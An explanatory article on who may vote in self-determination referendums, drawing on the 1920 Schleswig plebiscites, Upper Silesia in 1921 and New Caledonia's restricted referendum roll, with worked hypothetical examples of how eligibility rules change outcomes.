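# Voter eligibility disputes in self-determination referendums

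## What an eligibility rule contains and why it is disputed

A self-determination referendum is a vote in which a population chooses its political status, such as independence, autonomy or union with a state. Older texts call it a plebiscite, a term that the lawyers Moeckli and Reimann avoid in *Independence referendums in international law* because it is ambiguous and often has negative connotations. The practice is about as old as modern democracy. Massachusetts voted on declaring independence in 1776, and Avignon voted on its sovereignty in 1791, during the French Revolution. Later votes came in clusters after the First World War, during decolonisation, and when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. One dataset that Moeckli and Reimann cite lists 602 votes on sovereignty up to 2012, more than 100 of them on independence.

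The people entitled to vote in a referendum are its electorate, and someone must decide who they are before the vote. The list of their names is the roll. In a self-determination referendum, the dispute over the electorate can last longer than the campaign and can decide the result. Few voters give the roll much thought in a general election, because the law settled who may vote long ago and the same people will vote again in a few years.

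The inhabitants of Schleswig, a borderland between Denmark and Germany, voted in 1920 on which country to join. New Caledonia, a group of Pacific islands that France colonised in 1853, voted on independence three times between 2018 and 2021. Bougainville, an autonomous region of Papua New Guinea, held its independence vote in 2019. The United Nations planned a 1992 referendum in Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco claims, but never held it. An AI asked to follow humanity's collective choice would likewise need to know whose choices to collect.

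### Where the right comes from

The United Nations Charter lists friendly relations between nations, based on equal rights and the self-determination of peoples, among the organisation's purposes, but gives no procedure for applying that principle. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), also known as resolution 1514, went further. Its second paragraph gives all peoples the right to "freely determine their political status". Its fifth paragraph requires governing states to transfer all powers to the peoples of territories that are not yet independent, in accordance with their "freely expressed will and desire" and without distinction of race, creed or colour.

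The two main human rights covenants repeat the wording of the second paragraph, and the International Court of Justice has held that the right binds every state. In a 1975 opinion the court added that exercising the right requires a free and genuine expression of the will of the peoples concerned, though it allowed that special circumstances could make a consultation unnecessary. Moeckli and Reimann explain that international law recognises a right to independence only for colonies. Elsewhere it exists, if at all, as a last resort for a people whose state denies it any meaningful self-government. Governments can still agree to a vote where no right to one exists, as the British government did for Scotland.

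None of these texts defines a people. The 1960 declaration hands power to the peoples "of those territories", which could mean everyone who lives there or a nation with some members in refugee camps across the border. The ban on racial distinctions does not help much either. It seems to rule out a roll limited to one ethnic group, but a colony's indigenous people may object that including the coloniser's settlers lets the coloniser vote on its own departure.

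### Why the ordinary roll may not serve

Sometimes the roll for ordinary elections works well enough. Quebec in 1980 and 1995 and the Falkland Islands in 2013 both used their election franchise. The Falklands government considered changing it but decided against this for fear of appearing to rig the vote. Ellis (2018), in *Administration of Referendums*, a comparative study for the planners of the Bougainville vote, gives these examples alongside several in which the ordinary roll was no use.

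National elections usually decide eligibility by citizenship, but a self-determination referendum cannot use citizenship of the new state, because that state does not exist yet. That leaves birth and residence, which Moeckli and Reimann combine to get four groups of people. Hardly anyone objects to letting natives who still live in the territory vote. Disputes concern natives who live elsewhere, residents who came from elsewhere and, in the most marginal cases, people who are neither natives nor residents but have some other link, such as a parent.

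Settlement and flight make both middle groups large. A governing state may have encouraged its own citizens to move in, sometimes in order to outnumber the natives. The political theorist Rainer Bauböck, who generally wants legitimate residents to vote, makes an exception for recent settlers whom a government brought in to change the make-up of the population. His essay appears in *Independence Referendums*, a debate edited by Ziegler, Shaw and Bauböck (2014). War and repression drive out the people with the strongest reasons to want a different government. An ordinary roll lists whoever lives in the territory now, so it includes the settlers and omits the people who fled.

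In other places no usable register exists. In 1999 East Timor voted on whether to stay with Indonesia, which had ruled the territory since the 1970s. Using Indonesia's electoral administration would not have been credible, so the United Nations had to build a voter roll from nothing within a few months.

The law on ordinary referendums strongly favours using the ordinary electoral roll. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, adopted in 2022 by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, allows a minimum period of residence for citizens only in local and regional votes, and as a rule the period should not exceed six months. For self-determination votes, however, the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has accepted far longer periods. *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v.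 France* (2002) concerned French citizens in New Caledonia who could not vote on the territory's future. The committee reasoned that such a vote has to find out the opinion of the people "concerned" by that future, so a state may require proof of strong ties if the criteria are objective and the restriction is proportionate. It found the criteria reasonable only because France applied them strictly and solely to self-determination ballots; the complainants could still vote in every general election.

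### The six parts

An eligibility rule is the set of conditions, dates and procedures that decides who is on the roll. It has six parts: a qualifying tie, a reference date, a policy on absent people, a standard of proof, a system of appeals, and an authority that sets and enforces the other five. Some rules don't spell out all six, but the officials who compile the roll still have to settle each one.

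The qualifying tie is the link to the territory or people that a voter must have. It can be birth, descent, residence or membership of a group, and most rules offer several alternatives. In East Timor a voter had to be a native of the territory, have a parent who was, or be married to someone in either category. An Indonesian migrant who had lived there for twenty years could not vote, but the foreign wife of an emigrant's son could. By contrast, Catalonia's unofficial vote of 2014 admitted residents from outside Spain, after one year if they were European Union citizens and after three if they were not. Membership of a group is the vaguest tie. Southern Sudan's referendum law of 2009 admitted people with ancestors in one of the region's ethnic communities but did not list them. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observed the vote, criticised the omission. The legal scholar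 İlker Gökhan Şen thought the referendum commission may have been wise to refuse to write a list, given the violence between communities at the time.

The reference date is the past date at which officials test the tie, so that later arrivals do not count. Southern Sudan used 1 January 1956, the day Sudan became independent, fifty-five years before the vote. People with no southern ancestry could qualify only if they, their parents or their grandparents had lived in the south continuously since then. A restricted roll is one that excludes many current residents through a reference date or a long residence requirement. The argument for an old date is that it removes any reason to move people in before the vote. But it harms people who came later in good faith and have no other home, and the harm grows with every year the referendum is delayed.

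An eligibility rule must also deal with out-voters, people who qualify by birth or descent but live outside the territory. It can exclude them, let them vote from where they live, or require them to return. Scotland excluded them from its 2014 independence referendum, although the Scottish government planned to give all Scottish-born British citizens automatic citizenship of the new state. Ruvi Ziegler, who opened the debate in Ziegler and colleagues, thought this a mistake and wanted the electorate to match the future citizenry. The lawyer Bernard Ryan replied that nobody could base an electoral roll on a citizenship law that did not yet exist.

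Out-voters are also hard to count. Informal estimates of how many East Timorese would register in Indonesia ranged from a couple of thousand to 50,000, and 3,802 registered. For Southern Sudan, the first estimate of potential voters abroad was 1.5 million. Officials later cut it to about 153,500, and some 60,000 people registered. Ellis suspects that the early figures were high partly because people wanted the diaspora to look important. Negotiators' figures for exiles may be inflated for the same reason.

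Voters who have a qualifying tie generally need to prove it. Identification, in which officials check whether each applicant meets the criteria, depends heavily on what they accept as evidence. East Timor's first rules required identity documents, but violence had driven so many people from their homes without papers that the organisers also accepted a statement sworn before a religious leader or village chief. Southern Sudan also accepted the word of a chief, but European Union observers found nobody present to give it at 9 percent of the registration places they visited. Ellis describes a dilemma that no choice of documents removes, because measures that keep out unqualified applicants also tend to deter some qualified ones, and measures that help qualified applicants also help fraudulent ones.

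People whom officials have left off the roll can appeal to be added, and in many systems anyone can object to a name already on it. In East Timor the organisers displayed a draft roll for claims and objections before they made it final. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees an effective remedy in disputes over the right to vote, but deciding appeals takes time. Southern Sudan's law required a final register three months before polling day. The commission finished it one day before, and the vote could not be postponed to allow more time because the peace agreement had fixed its date. If appeals can run as long as they need to, a party that fears the result can delay the vote by filing more of them.

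Last, somebody must have the authority to make the rule and carry it out. The voters cannot do this themselves, because a vote on who may vote would already need voters. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Indonesia and Portugal, the former colonial power, set East Timor's electorate by treaty and left the United Nations to run the vote. In October 2012 the British and Scottish governments agreed that Scotland's referendum would use the roll for local and Scottish parliamentary elections, which includes resident citizens of other European Union countries. The Scottish Parliament could add to the roll, and it gave the vote to 16- and 17-year-olds. According to Ellis, the Scottish government wanted a lower voting age anyway, and also believed that young people were more likely to vote Yes.

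That is a fairly mild example of an authority with a stake in the result, and both sides had accepted the arrangement in advance. There was no such agreement in Catalonia in 2017. The regional government passed its own law for the vote, which Spain treated as illegal. Without access to Spanish electoral data, Catalan officials drew up a separate register by methods they kept secret. Because no outsider could check how the eligibility criteria had been applied, it hardly mattered whether they were fair. Guy Laforest and Eric Montigny, who study Quebec, argue that nothing matters more in independence referendums than mutual consent between the existing state and those who want to leave it. They would even accept a franchise they think wrong, such as the vote for 16-year-olds, if both sides had agreed to it.

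### An invented island

A hypothetical island has 1,000 resident natives, 300 settlers from the governing state and 200 natives living in exile. Of these groups, 55 percent of the resident natives, 10 percent of the settlers and 90 percent of the exiles want independence. Everyone on the roll votes, and a simple majority decides.

| Who may vote | Voters | Votes for independence | Share | Result |
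|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident natives | 1,000 | 550 | 55.0% | Independence |
| All residents | 1,300 | 580 | 44.6% | No change |
| Natives, including exiles | 1,200 | 730 | 60.8% | Independence |
| Everyone | 1,500 | 760 | 50.7% | Independence |

The result changes from one row to the next, although no one's opinion does. The settlers and the exiles are both disputed groups, meaning people whom one side wants on the roll and the other wants off it. In this example, the governing state wins only if the settlers are included and the exiles are excluded. If both groups are included, it loses by 20 votes.

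The sums behind the table are short. The resident natives alone put independence 50 votes above half. Each extra voter raises the half-way mark by 0.5. A settler supplies 0.1 of a vote for independence on average, so adding one costs the independence side 0.4. An exile supplies 0.9 and adds 0.4. With *s* settlers and *e* exiles on the roll, independence wins when

50 − 0.4*s* + 0.4*e* > 0, that is, when *s* − *e* < 125.

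On this island, then, only the difference between the two numbers matters, and the less conspicuous parts of the rule can change it. Suppose that the exiles have no vote and that ten settlers arrived each year for thirty years. If the reference date admits the first twelve years of arrivals, 120 settlers are on the roll and independence wins, but a date one year later raises the number to 130 and independence loses.

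Requirements for proof can also change the result. Suppose everyone is back on the roll, so the difference is 100, but each exile must produce an original birth certificate. If 26 of the 200 exiles cannot, and their opinions are typical of exiles, the difference rises to 126 and independence loses, even though both sides had agreed that every exile could vote.

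## Birthplace, long residence and expulsion in the 1920 Schleswig plebiscites

Like the invented island, Schleswig had both settlers from the governing state and exiled natives whose right to vote was disputed. Danish kings ruled the borderland until Prussia and Austria conquered it in 1864. Two years later the Peace of Prague promised the people of its northern districts a vote on returning to Denmark. Prussia never held that vote, and a later treaty cancelled the promise. Over the next half-century many pro-Danish inhabitants emigrated to Denmark and the authorities expelled others, while officials, railwaymen and soldiers moved in from the south. After Germany's defeat in 1918, Denmark asked the Paris peace conference for the promised vote. According to the notes in the US State Department's *Section XII.—Schleswig (Art. 109 to 114)*, Germany accepted a vote but objected to the area proposed,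 and the Allies answered that Prussia had evaded its promise of 1866.

### Article 109, clause by clause

Article 109 of the Treaty of Versailles gave the vote "to all persons, without distinction of sex" who were at least 20 on 10 January 1920, the day the treaty came into force, and had a qualifying tie to the zone where the vote took place. They qualified if they were born there, had been domiciled (had their permanent home) there since before 1 January 1900, or had been expelled by the German authorities and lost their home there.

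The age limit and the votes for women were already familiar, because Germany had lowered its voting age from 25 to 20 and enfranchised women for the National Assembly election of January 1919. Article 109 widened the vote further mainly by not requiring citizenship. Only Germans could vote in 1919, and northern Schleswig had thousands of residents who were Danish subjects, including the "optants", who had chosen Danish citizenship after the conquest, and their children. Lassen's *Valg mellem tysk og dansk* (1976), a study of a hundred years of elections in the region, estimates that about 9,500 pro-Danish residents who could not vote in 1919 could do so in 1920.

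Birth was the broadest of the three grounds for eligibility. It admitted every adult native, whatever their nationality and wherever they lived, including people who had emigrated before 1864. Larsen (2020), in *Kom hjem og stem*, a local history of the vote in the parish of Skodborg, notes that people qualified even if they had spent only the day of their birth in the region. One woman who came to vote at Elstrup had been born there by chance to members of a travelling circus.

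The domicile clause admitted people born elsewhere who had settled in the zone long ago. Lassen counts 6,001 of them in the northern zone, about 3,000 from Denmark and 2,600 from the south. The clause excluded everyone born elsewhere who had arrived in the past twenty years, such as a German customs officer posted there in 1905 or a Danish woman who had married a local farmer that year. The youngest voters were born in the first days of January 1900, so whether or not anyone planned it, everyone who qualified by residence had lived in the zone for at least as long as the youngest voters had been alive.

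The expulsion clause covered people who qualified by neither birthplace nor long residence, many of them Danish shop assistants and farmhands whom the authorities had deported. Even a short stay before the expulsion was enough. An association of Schleswigers in Denmark advised that people to whom the Germans had refused a new residence permit would probably qualify as well. The clause added only 254 people to the roll of the northern zone, because exiles born in Schleswig already qualified by birth.

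Lassen's figures for that zone, known as Zone I, show how much more the birth clause mattered:

| How the voter qualified | Voters | Share of the roll |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the zone and living there | 77,054 | 69.3% |
| Born elsewhere, resident since before 1900 | 6,001 | 5.4% |
| Born in the zone, living outside it | 27,853 | 25.0% |
| Born elsewhere, expelled | 254 | 0.2% |
| Whole roll | 111,191 | |

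(The four groups fall 29 short of the total because Lassen's figures for Tønder county do not quite add up.)

Residents voted in the commune, the smallest unit of local government, where they had lived on 1 January 1919. Natives who had moved away voted in the commune where they were born, and people who had been expelled voted in the commune they had been forced to leave. These rules prevented people from choosing to vote where the result looked close.

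Committees in each commune decided who qualified, drew up the roll and displayed it publicly. Residents needed to do little, but out-voters had to apply in writing and enclose documents. A successful applicant living in Denmark received an identity card with a photograph, which a parish officer or police chief had to certify. The card also served as a passport at the border and as a train ticket if the real one did not arrive in time. Someone near Aabenraa got hold of the lists of Danish out-voters and falsely notified them, on official-looking cards, that they were not on the roll. The committees had only a month for this work, since Zone I voted on 10 February.

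### An "or" in place of an "and"

Neither side had asked for votes for natives who had moved away without being expelled. The Voters' Association, the political organisation of the Danish minority, first proposed to admit natives who still lived in northern Schleswig, anyone who had lived there for ten years, and natives whom the authorities had expelled. The German leaders wanted all adult residents to vote. The draft treaty that the Allies presented on 7 May 1919 admitted anyone who was born in the area, had lived there since 1900, or had been expelled. Lassen believes that the intention was to require both birth and residence, and that an "and" became an "or" by mistake.

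That may explain how the word got in, but not why it stayed. According to Larsen, the Danish government protested against the birth clause but could not get it changed. The Allies also admitted absent natives to the plebiscites in East Prussia and Upper Silesia. In the Austrian region of Carinthia, however, they required voters to live in the area (Osojnik and Maver 2021, in *Plebiscites in Europe after the First World War*), so by then, at least, the drafters knew how to exclude people who had left.

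The Danish objection concerned the children of German officials. Customs officers, pastors, teachers and railwaymen had often served in the region for a few years when they were young, had children there and moved on. Those children were now adults and counted as natives under the treaty. At Hviding, a parish with a border station, 44 out-voters came from the south and all of them voted German. Five were children of former pastors and 39 of station staff. Every resident native of the parish voted Danish. A local informant elsewhere wrote that such voters caused sorrow and bitterness because they helped decide the future of people they would never live among.

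Both countries worked to bring their supporters in to vote. Denmark made the journey free, gave state employees paid leave and ran nineteen special trains. The Auckland Star's *Slesvig Plebiscite* (1920) reported that ten steamers, along with the trains, had carried ten thousand Schleswigers from Denmark. According to Larsen, up to 40 percent of voters in Skodborg had travelled there. The treaty also promised that soldiers in the German army who were native to the area could come home to vote, and some prisoners of war arrived barely in time. Morten Schultz, whom the French had captured in German uniform, reached his parents' house near Skodborg on the night of 8 February and voted on the 10th.

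Lassen gives 16,638 out-voters from the north and 11,069 from the south. These must be registered voters, since only about 24,000 out-voters cast a valid vote. Grænseforeningen's *Folkeafstemningen 1920* (2020), which relies on the historian Hans Schultz Hansen, gives about 15,000 arrivals from the north and 9,000 from the south.

In the towns, out-voters put their ballots in a separate box, so there is a record of how they voted. In the countryside everyone used the same box, and afterwards the Voters' Association asked its local contacts how they thought the visitors had voted. These contacts were all on the Danish side, but they did not assume that everyone from the south had voted German and everyone from the north Danish. They estimated that more than 700 people from the south had voted Danish and about 125 from the north had voted German. Their reports were incomplete and left out,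 for example, Charitas Dietrich, a German pastor's daughter born in the parish of Roager, who came back and voted for Denmark because she held that the land was Danish and her family had been strangers there.

From this material Lassen estimates that out-voters cast 15,186 votes for Denmark and 8,861 for Germany. Denmark won 63 percent of their votes, compared with 78 percent of residents' votes. The out-voters therefore increased Denmark's lead by about 6,300 votes but reduced its share of the total. They cast more than a third of the German votes in Zone I but only a fifth of the Danish votes.

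In the towns and market villages, the out-voters did change the majority. Residents there voted for Denmark by 9,916 to 8,852. Out-voters chose Germany by 4,444 to 2,652, so Germany won the towns as a group by 13,296 to 12,568. No single town changed sides, but in Sønderborg the out-voters increased Germany's lead from two votes among residents (1,682 to 1,680) to 572.

### The residents who could not vote

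Germans complained far more about the reference date, and said the people it excluded had been "robbed" of their votes. The Danish minority originally asked for ten years' residence. Lassen traces the longer period to Ernst Christiansen, a newspaper editor in Flensburg, the largest city in Schleswig, who obtained it as part of a compromise over the voting age. The pro-Danish party in Flensburg wanted to exclude people who had moved to the city since the turn of the century from the vote.

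The January 1919 election makes it possible to estimate how many pro-German residents the date excluded. The Danish minority boycotted that election, so nearly all of the roughly 24,500 people who voted in northern Schleswig were pro-German. A year later only about 16,500 residents voted for Germany. Lassen attributes most of the difference of roughly 8,000 to the date. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because some Social Democrats who voted in 1919 were pro-Danish, and some soldiers and officials had left the region before the plebiscite.

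These estimates let us repeat the invented-island exercise with something close to real votes. The third row gives the official result, and the others combine Lassen's estimates, all rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Who may vote in Zone I | For Denmark | For Germany | Danish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natives still living there | 56,900 | 13,900 | 80.4% |
| The same, plus residents since before 1900 | 59,900 | 16,500 | 78.4% |
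| Everyone under Article 109 | 75,400 | 25,300 | 74.9% |
| All adult residents, whenever they came | 59,900 | 24,500 | 71.0% |
| All adult residents and all out-voters | 75,100 | 33,400 | 69.2% |

Denmark wins by more than two to one in every row. The last two rows slightly understate its share, because they leave out an unknown number of pro-Danish newcomers whom the date also excluded. The disputed groups were large, but they could not have changed the result because the settled population favoured Denmark so heavily.

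The cutoff date excluded a larger share of voters in Flensburg, in the southern zone, Zone II. The city had 38,785 voters in 1919 but 29,312 resident voters in 1920. Lassen estimates that Denmark won the votes of 25.9 percent of these residents and would have won about 19 percent if every adult resident had been on the roll. Even with a quarter of the city's electorate excluded, the pro-Danish side fell far short of a majority.

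### Zones as electorates

An electorate also depends on the boundary of the voting area and the unit in which officials count votes. Article 109 used a different unit in each zone. In Zone I, northern Schleswig, officials counted all votes as one block, so the majority in the whole zone decided for every town in it. In Zone II, a narrower strip that included Flensburg, they counted by commune. Zone II voted on 14 March, almost five weeks after Zone I, so its inhabitants already knew the first result.

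Leaders of the Danish minority asked in November 1918 for northern Schleswig to vote as a whole. Denmark's envoy made the same request in Paris in February 1919 and asked for votes further south to be counted by commune. When Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, expressed doubts about communal voting, the French delegate André Tardieu explained the Danish position. According to the minutes reported in Slosson's *Treaty with Germany*, he said the Danes were sure of a majority in the first zone but feared that the second would go to Germany as a unit even if many of its communes were pro-Danish. Denmark thus asked for the method likely to give it the most territory in each zone.

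German representatives were no more consistent. According to Lassen, they first sought a block vote over a much larger area, perhaps all the land down to the river Eider, where the German south would have outvoted the Danish north. When that failed, they argued for deciding the result commune by commune.

The Allies at first planned a third zone, reaching south to the Eider and including the city of Schleswig. They dropped it in June 1919 at the request of the Danish government, which did not want a territory with so many Germans. Osojnik and Maver add that the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that Germany would refuse to sign the treaty.

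Zone I voted for Denmark by 75,431 to 25,329, and Zone II voted for Germany by 51,724 to 12,800. (Published totals differ by a few votes.) If the two zones had been counted as a single block, Denmark would have won by 88,231 votes to 77,053, or 53.4 percent, and would have gained Flensburg, where three-quarters of the voters chose Germany. Including the third zone would have reversed that result if Germany had led there by about 11,200 votes. No change to the ties that qualified people to vote in Zone I could have affected the outcome nearly as much as these decisions about the zones.

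The towns in Zone I with German majorities went to Denmark anyway. Germany won between 76 and 77 percent of the vote in Tønder, 73 percent in Højer, 56 percent in Sønderborg and 55 percent in Aabenraa. Sønderborg and Aabenraa were surrounded by pro-Danish countryside, so they could hardly have stayed German under any scheme. But Tønder and Højer lay beside the zone's southern edge, and counting by commune could have kept them in Germany.

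### Clausen's line and Tiedje's line

The southern edge of Zone I closely followed a line that the Danish historian Hans Victor Clausen had worked out in the 1890s, after travelling through the borderland to find out where people felt Danish. He gave more weight to the countryside than to the towns, whose people he regarded as less rooted in the region, much as Article 109 favoured long-standing residents over newer ones. He knew that Tønder was pro-German but put it on the Danish side because it depended economically on the pro-Danish villages around it.

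Johannes Tiedje, the German foreign ministry's expert on Schleswig, proposed the alternative. He was a pro-Danish pastor's son, born in Skrydstrup, and he returned as an out-voter on 10 February, to the disappointment of the Danes there. His line ran further north than Clausen's. It left Tønder, Højer, Tinglev and some land north of Flensburg in Germany, and he intended it to leave minorities of about equal size on both sides. The border that was adopted put perhaps 30,000 to 35,000 pro-German people on the Danish side, but only 6,000 to 8,000 pro-Danish people on the German side.

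The principle of equal minorities gives each state a reason to treat the other's people well, but a line drawn to balance the minorities must put some people in a country that they and their neighbours voted against. A declaration that German representatives agreed at Neumünster in April 1919 went further, and would have given Denmark only those communes where two-thirds of everyone entitled to vote chose it. Zone I as a whole would have passed even that test, by a little over one percentage point.

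Tiedje's supporters could point out that the nine parishes around Løgumkloster, which the German side particularly disputed after the vote, had returned a German majority at every election from 1884 to 1912. But only male German citizens over 25 could vote in those elections, and many pro-Danish men stayed at home because their candidate could not win. In 1920 the residents of the nine parishes voted for Denmark by 2,766 to 2,031. Even if all 2,270 people who had voted there in January 1919 had been able to vote for Germany, Germany would have lost.

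Under the treaty, the vote did not automatically determine the border. The commissioners who supervised the plebiscites had to propose a line, and Article 110 required them to consider geography and the economy as well as the votes. They split evenly. The French and Norwegian members wanted to give Denmark a fifth of Zone II, and the British and Swedish members wanted to follow the vote. In May 1920 the Conference of Ambassadors, which represented the victorious powers, chose to follow the vote. Only three tiny communes in Zone II had voted Danish, all on the North Sea island of Föhr and far from any possible land border, so the frontier followed the line between the zones.

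Many people resented the new border. Germans complained for years about Tønder and the block count, and in Denmark the loss of Flensburg helped set off a constitutional crisis. But nobody fought over the border, and apart from the German occupation in the Second World War it has stayed in force. The size of the majorities must be a large part of the reason, since no plausible change to the roll would have reversed either result. It also helped that the treaty had fixed the consequences in Zone I in advance, so the losers could not hope to win back a district by arguing about the map. Adults left on the side they did not want could also choose the other nationality within two years, and kept their land even though they had to move. Sizeable minorities stayed, and nordics.info's *Drawing the German-Danish border* notes that they still live on both sides.

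### Upper Silesia in 1921

Upper Silesia, an industrial region that both Germany and Poland claimed, voted on 20 March 1921. The Treaty of Versailles gave it much the same rule as Schleswig, including votes for absent natives, but let the supervising commission choose the reference date. Osojnik and Maver report that the birth clause was a French idea, intended to help Poland. The Poles turned against it when it became clear that Germany could benefit, and they won French support, but the British insisted on keeping it. Voters from outside the region were far more numerous than in Schleswig, and most of them voted for Germany.

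Germany won 59.6 percent of nearly 1.2 million votes, against 40.3 percent for Poland, a majority of about 230,000. The out-voters could have produced that majority only if they favoured Germany by the same number. If nine in ten of them voted German, that would have taken nearly 290,000 out-voters, or about a quarter of everyone who voted. The historian T. Hunt Tooley concluded that they did not decisively tip the balance. EBSCO's *Plebiscite Splits Upper Silesia Between Poland and Germany* records the Polish complaint that Germany had brought in many more non-residents. This was a reasonable objection to the rule, but removing these voters would not have given Poland a majority.

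The total mattered less in Upper Silesia than in Zone I because the treaty required votes to be counted by commune and, as in Schleswig, required the commissioners to consider geography and the economy. The towns had mostly voted German and the countryside around them Polish. In the industrial triangle of Bytom, Gliwice and Katowice, which both states wanted most, Germany's lead was not large. Out-voters who could not reverse the overall result might still have reversed it in individual communes, as they had in the towns of northern Schleswig taken together.

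The commissioners could not agree on a border. On 1 May the Polish leader Wojciech Korfanty announced that the ambassadors had chosen the border more favourable to Germany, although they had not yet considered the matter. An uprising followed within days. About 50,000 pro-Polish and 35,000 pro-German fighters took part, and some 4,000 people died. The two sides had already fought in 1919 and 1920, before the vote, so a different electoral roll would probably not have prevented the violence.

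The Allies handed the problem to the League of Nations, which divided the region in October 1921. Germany kept about 70 percent of the land, and Poland received 59 of the 67 coal mines.

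## New Caledonia's restricted roll and the effort to reopen it

In 1998, French and local politicians settled who could vote on New Caledonia's independence, two decades before the first ballot. In Schleswig and Upper Silesia, by contrast, the votes took place within two years of the Allies writing the eligibility rules. Between 1998 and the first ballot, the number of New Caledonia's residents who could not vote on independence grew.

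The indigenous Kanak wanted a restricted roll because immigration had already made them a minority. France used the islands as a penal colony from 1864, gave much of the Kanak's land to settlers and kept most Kanak from voting until the 1950s, when they still made up about half of the population. Around 1970 a boom in nickel mining drew thousands of workers from mainland France and other French islands in the Pacific, and by 1976 only about 42 percent of the inhabitants were Kanak, a share that has changed little since. Some of the immigration was deliberate policy. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that in the long run only a majority of people from outside the Pacific would prevent a nationalist claim by the indigenous population, and he recommended immigration from the mainland and from Réunion.

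At a meeting near Paris in 1983, pro-independence leaders accepted that the descendants of convicts and settlers, whom they called victims of history, could take part in a vote alongside Kanak. That left recent arrivals as the main disputed group.

In September 1987 France held a referendum on New Caledonia's independence, open to anyone who had lived in the territory for three years. The FLNKS (Kanak and Socialist National Liberation Front), a coalition of pro-independence parties, told its supporters to boycott it. Turnout was about 59 percent, and 98 percent of those who voted chose to remain French. The vote did not end the conflict. In the spring of 1988 militants took gendarmes hostage on the island of Ouvéa, and 25 people died in the attack and the army's rescue operation.

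### The accords of 1988 and 1998

The two sides made peace in June 1988 with the Matignon accords. According to *Les accords de Matignon* (2026), an article in the territory's main newspaper, Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, Prime Minister Michel Rocard led the negotiations. Jean-Marie Tjibaou approved the accords for the FLNKS and Jacques Lafleur for the RPCR, the largest party opposed to independence. The accords promised a vote on independence in 1998, open to everyone entitled to vote in the November 1988 referendum on the accords themselves and to their descendants as they came of age. These were the "populations concerned" by the territory's future.

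The reference date was a compromise. The FLNKS made sure nobody who arrived after 1988 could vote, so France had no reason to send more settlers before the ballot. The loyalists, as opponents of independence call themselves, secured the vote for everyone already living there, including migrants who had come during the nickel boom.

In 1998, neither side wanted a simple yes-or-no vote, so they signed the Nouméa Accord on 5 May instead, and 72 percent of those who voted in November approved it. The accord postponed the decision for 15 to 20 years, during which France would hand over most powers of government, and allowed up to three referendums. If voters rejected independence, a third of the members of Congress, the territory's parliament, could ask for another vote. Officials would count the whole territory as one block, as in Zone I in Schleswig, so that no province could leave or stay by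 itself.

### Three rolls

New Caledonia has kept three electoral rolls since the accord. The figures come from *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux du rapporteur* (Metzdorf, 2024). Nicolas Metzdorf, a loyalist who represents New Caledonia in the French National Assembly, wrote it to support a bill that would widen the provincial roll.

| Roll | Elections | Names on it |
|---|---|---|
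| General | French presidential, parliamentary, European and municipal elections | 221,597 (February 2024) |
| Provincial | The three provincial assemblies and Congress | 178,374 (2023) |
| Referendum | The votes on independence | 184,364 (December 2021) |

The provincial roll also defines New Caledonian citizenship, a status within French nationality that gives holders some priority for local jobs. Under the Nouméa Accord, this citizenship was to become a nationality if the territory chose independence. The provincial roll therefore mattered to independence, although it played no direct part in the referendums.

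Metzdorf writes that the negotiators meant the referendum electorate to be narrower than the provincial one, because more was at stake. Bas (2018), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, a French Senate report, describes the referendum electorate as appreciably wider. Each is right about a different group. Migrants needed twenty years' residence to vote in the referendum but only ten for provincial elections, while people born in the territory could often vote in the referendum even when they could not vote in provincial elections.

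### The routes in article 218

Article 218 of Organic Law 99-209 (1999) requires referendum voters to be on the general roll and to meet one of eight conditions.

| Route | Condition |
|---|---|
| a | Could vote in the November 1998 referendum, which required residence since 6 November 1988 |
| b | Met that residence condition but had not registered |
| c | Missed it only because of an absence for family, work or medical reasons |
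| d | Has or has had customary civil status, or was born in New Caledonia and has had the centre of their "material and moral interests" there |
| e | Has a parent born in New Caledonia and has the centre of their interests there |
| f | Can prove twenty years' continuous residence by the date of the vote, and at the latest by 31 December 2014 |
| g | Was born before 1989 and lived there from 1988 to 1998 |
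| h | Was born in 1989 or later and has a parent who met the conditions to vote in 1998 |

Customary civil status, which Kanak inherit from their parents, places a person's family life and property under Kanak custom instead of the French civil code. People with this status qualify under route d without showing how long they have lived in the territory or where their interests lie. This is the only route restricted to one ethnic group. Everyone else born in the territory has to meet the test of interests, which is based on where a person's home, work and family are.

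Route f is the only one open to a migrant who arrived after 1988 and has no parent from the territory. Such a person must have arrived by the end of 1994, however late the vote takes place. Under the Nouméa Accord, the deadline for completing twenty years' residence was 2013, and the law extended it by a year. Periods away for study, national service, work, family or medical reasons do not interrupt residence for people who already lived there.

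Everyone must first be on the general roll, so natives who have settled elsewhere and registered there cannot vote. In Schleswig, Article 109 allowed such people to vote, and trainloads of them returned to do so.

A commission at each polling station decides who belongs on the referendum roll. According to Bas, a judge chairs it, and the other members are an official, the mayor and two local voters, in practice one from each political camp. An independent expert supplied by the United Nations attends but cannot vote.

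### Three invented voters

Suppose three people want to vote in November 2018. Jean, a Kanak born on Lifou in 1990, has customary status. He worked in Lyon for six years, registered to vote there, and came home in March. Six months' residence is enough to get him back on the general roll, which is all he needs to qualify under route d.

Claire, a teacher from Brittany, moved to Nouméa, the capital, in January 1995 and has lived there ever since. She cannot vote because she was a few weeks short of twenty years' residence on the cutoff date, 31 December 2014. By polling day she has lived there for nearly 24 years, but the time since the cutoff does not count.

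Théo was born in Nouméa in August 2000, a year after his parents arrived from Marseille, and has always lived there. So he also qualifies under route d, although neither of his parents does. The youngest member of a family of newcomers could thus be the only one entitled to vote on independence.

The rules for provincial elections reverse Claire's and Théo's eligibility. Claire can vote if she was on the general roll in 1998, because she has since lived in New Caledonia for ten years. Théo could not vote until 2026, because his parents arrived too late to be on any list from 1998.

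### Kanak missing from the roll

Customary status did not help people who were not on the general roll, and many Kanak were not. In 2016 the territory's customary affairs office counted 90,749 people of voting age with customary status, but only about 65,000 of them were on the general roll. This alarmed pro-independence parties, which expected most of those who were missing to vote for independence.

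The gap of more than 25,000 was an overestimate, because the register of customary status contained duplicates and people who had died. Bas explains that the government then compared the register with other records, such as those for social security, free medical care and postal addresses. This reduced the number of eligible people missing from the general roll to about 11,000, of whom 7,000 had customary status and 4,000 ordinary civil status. The reduced figure was equal to about 6 percent of the eventual electorate.

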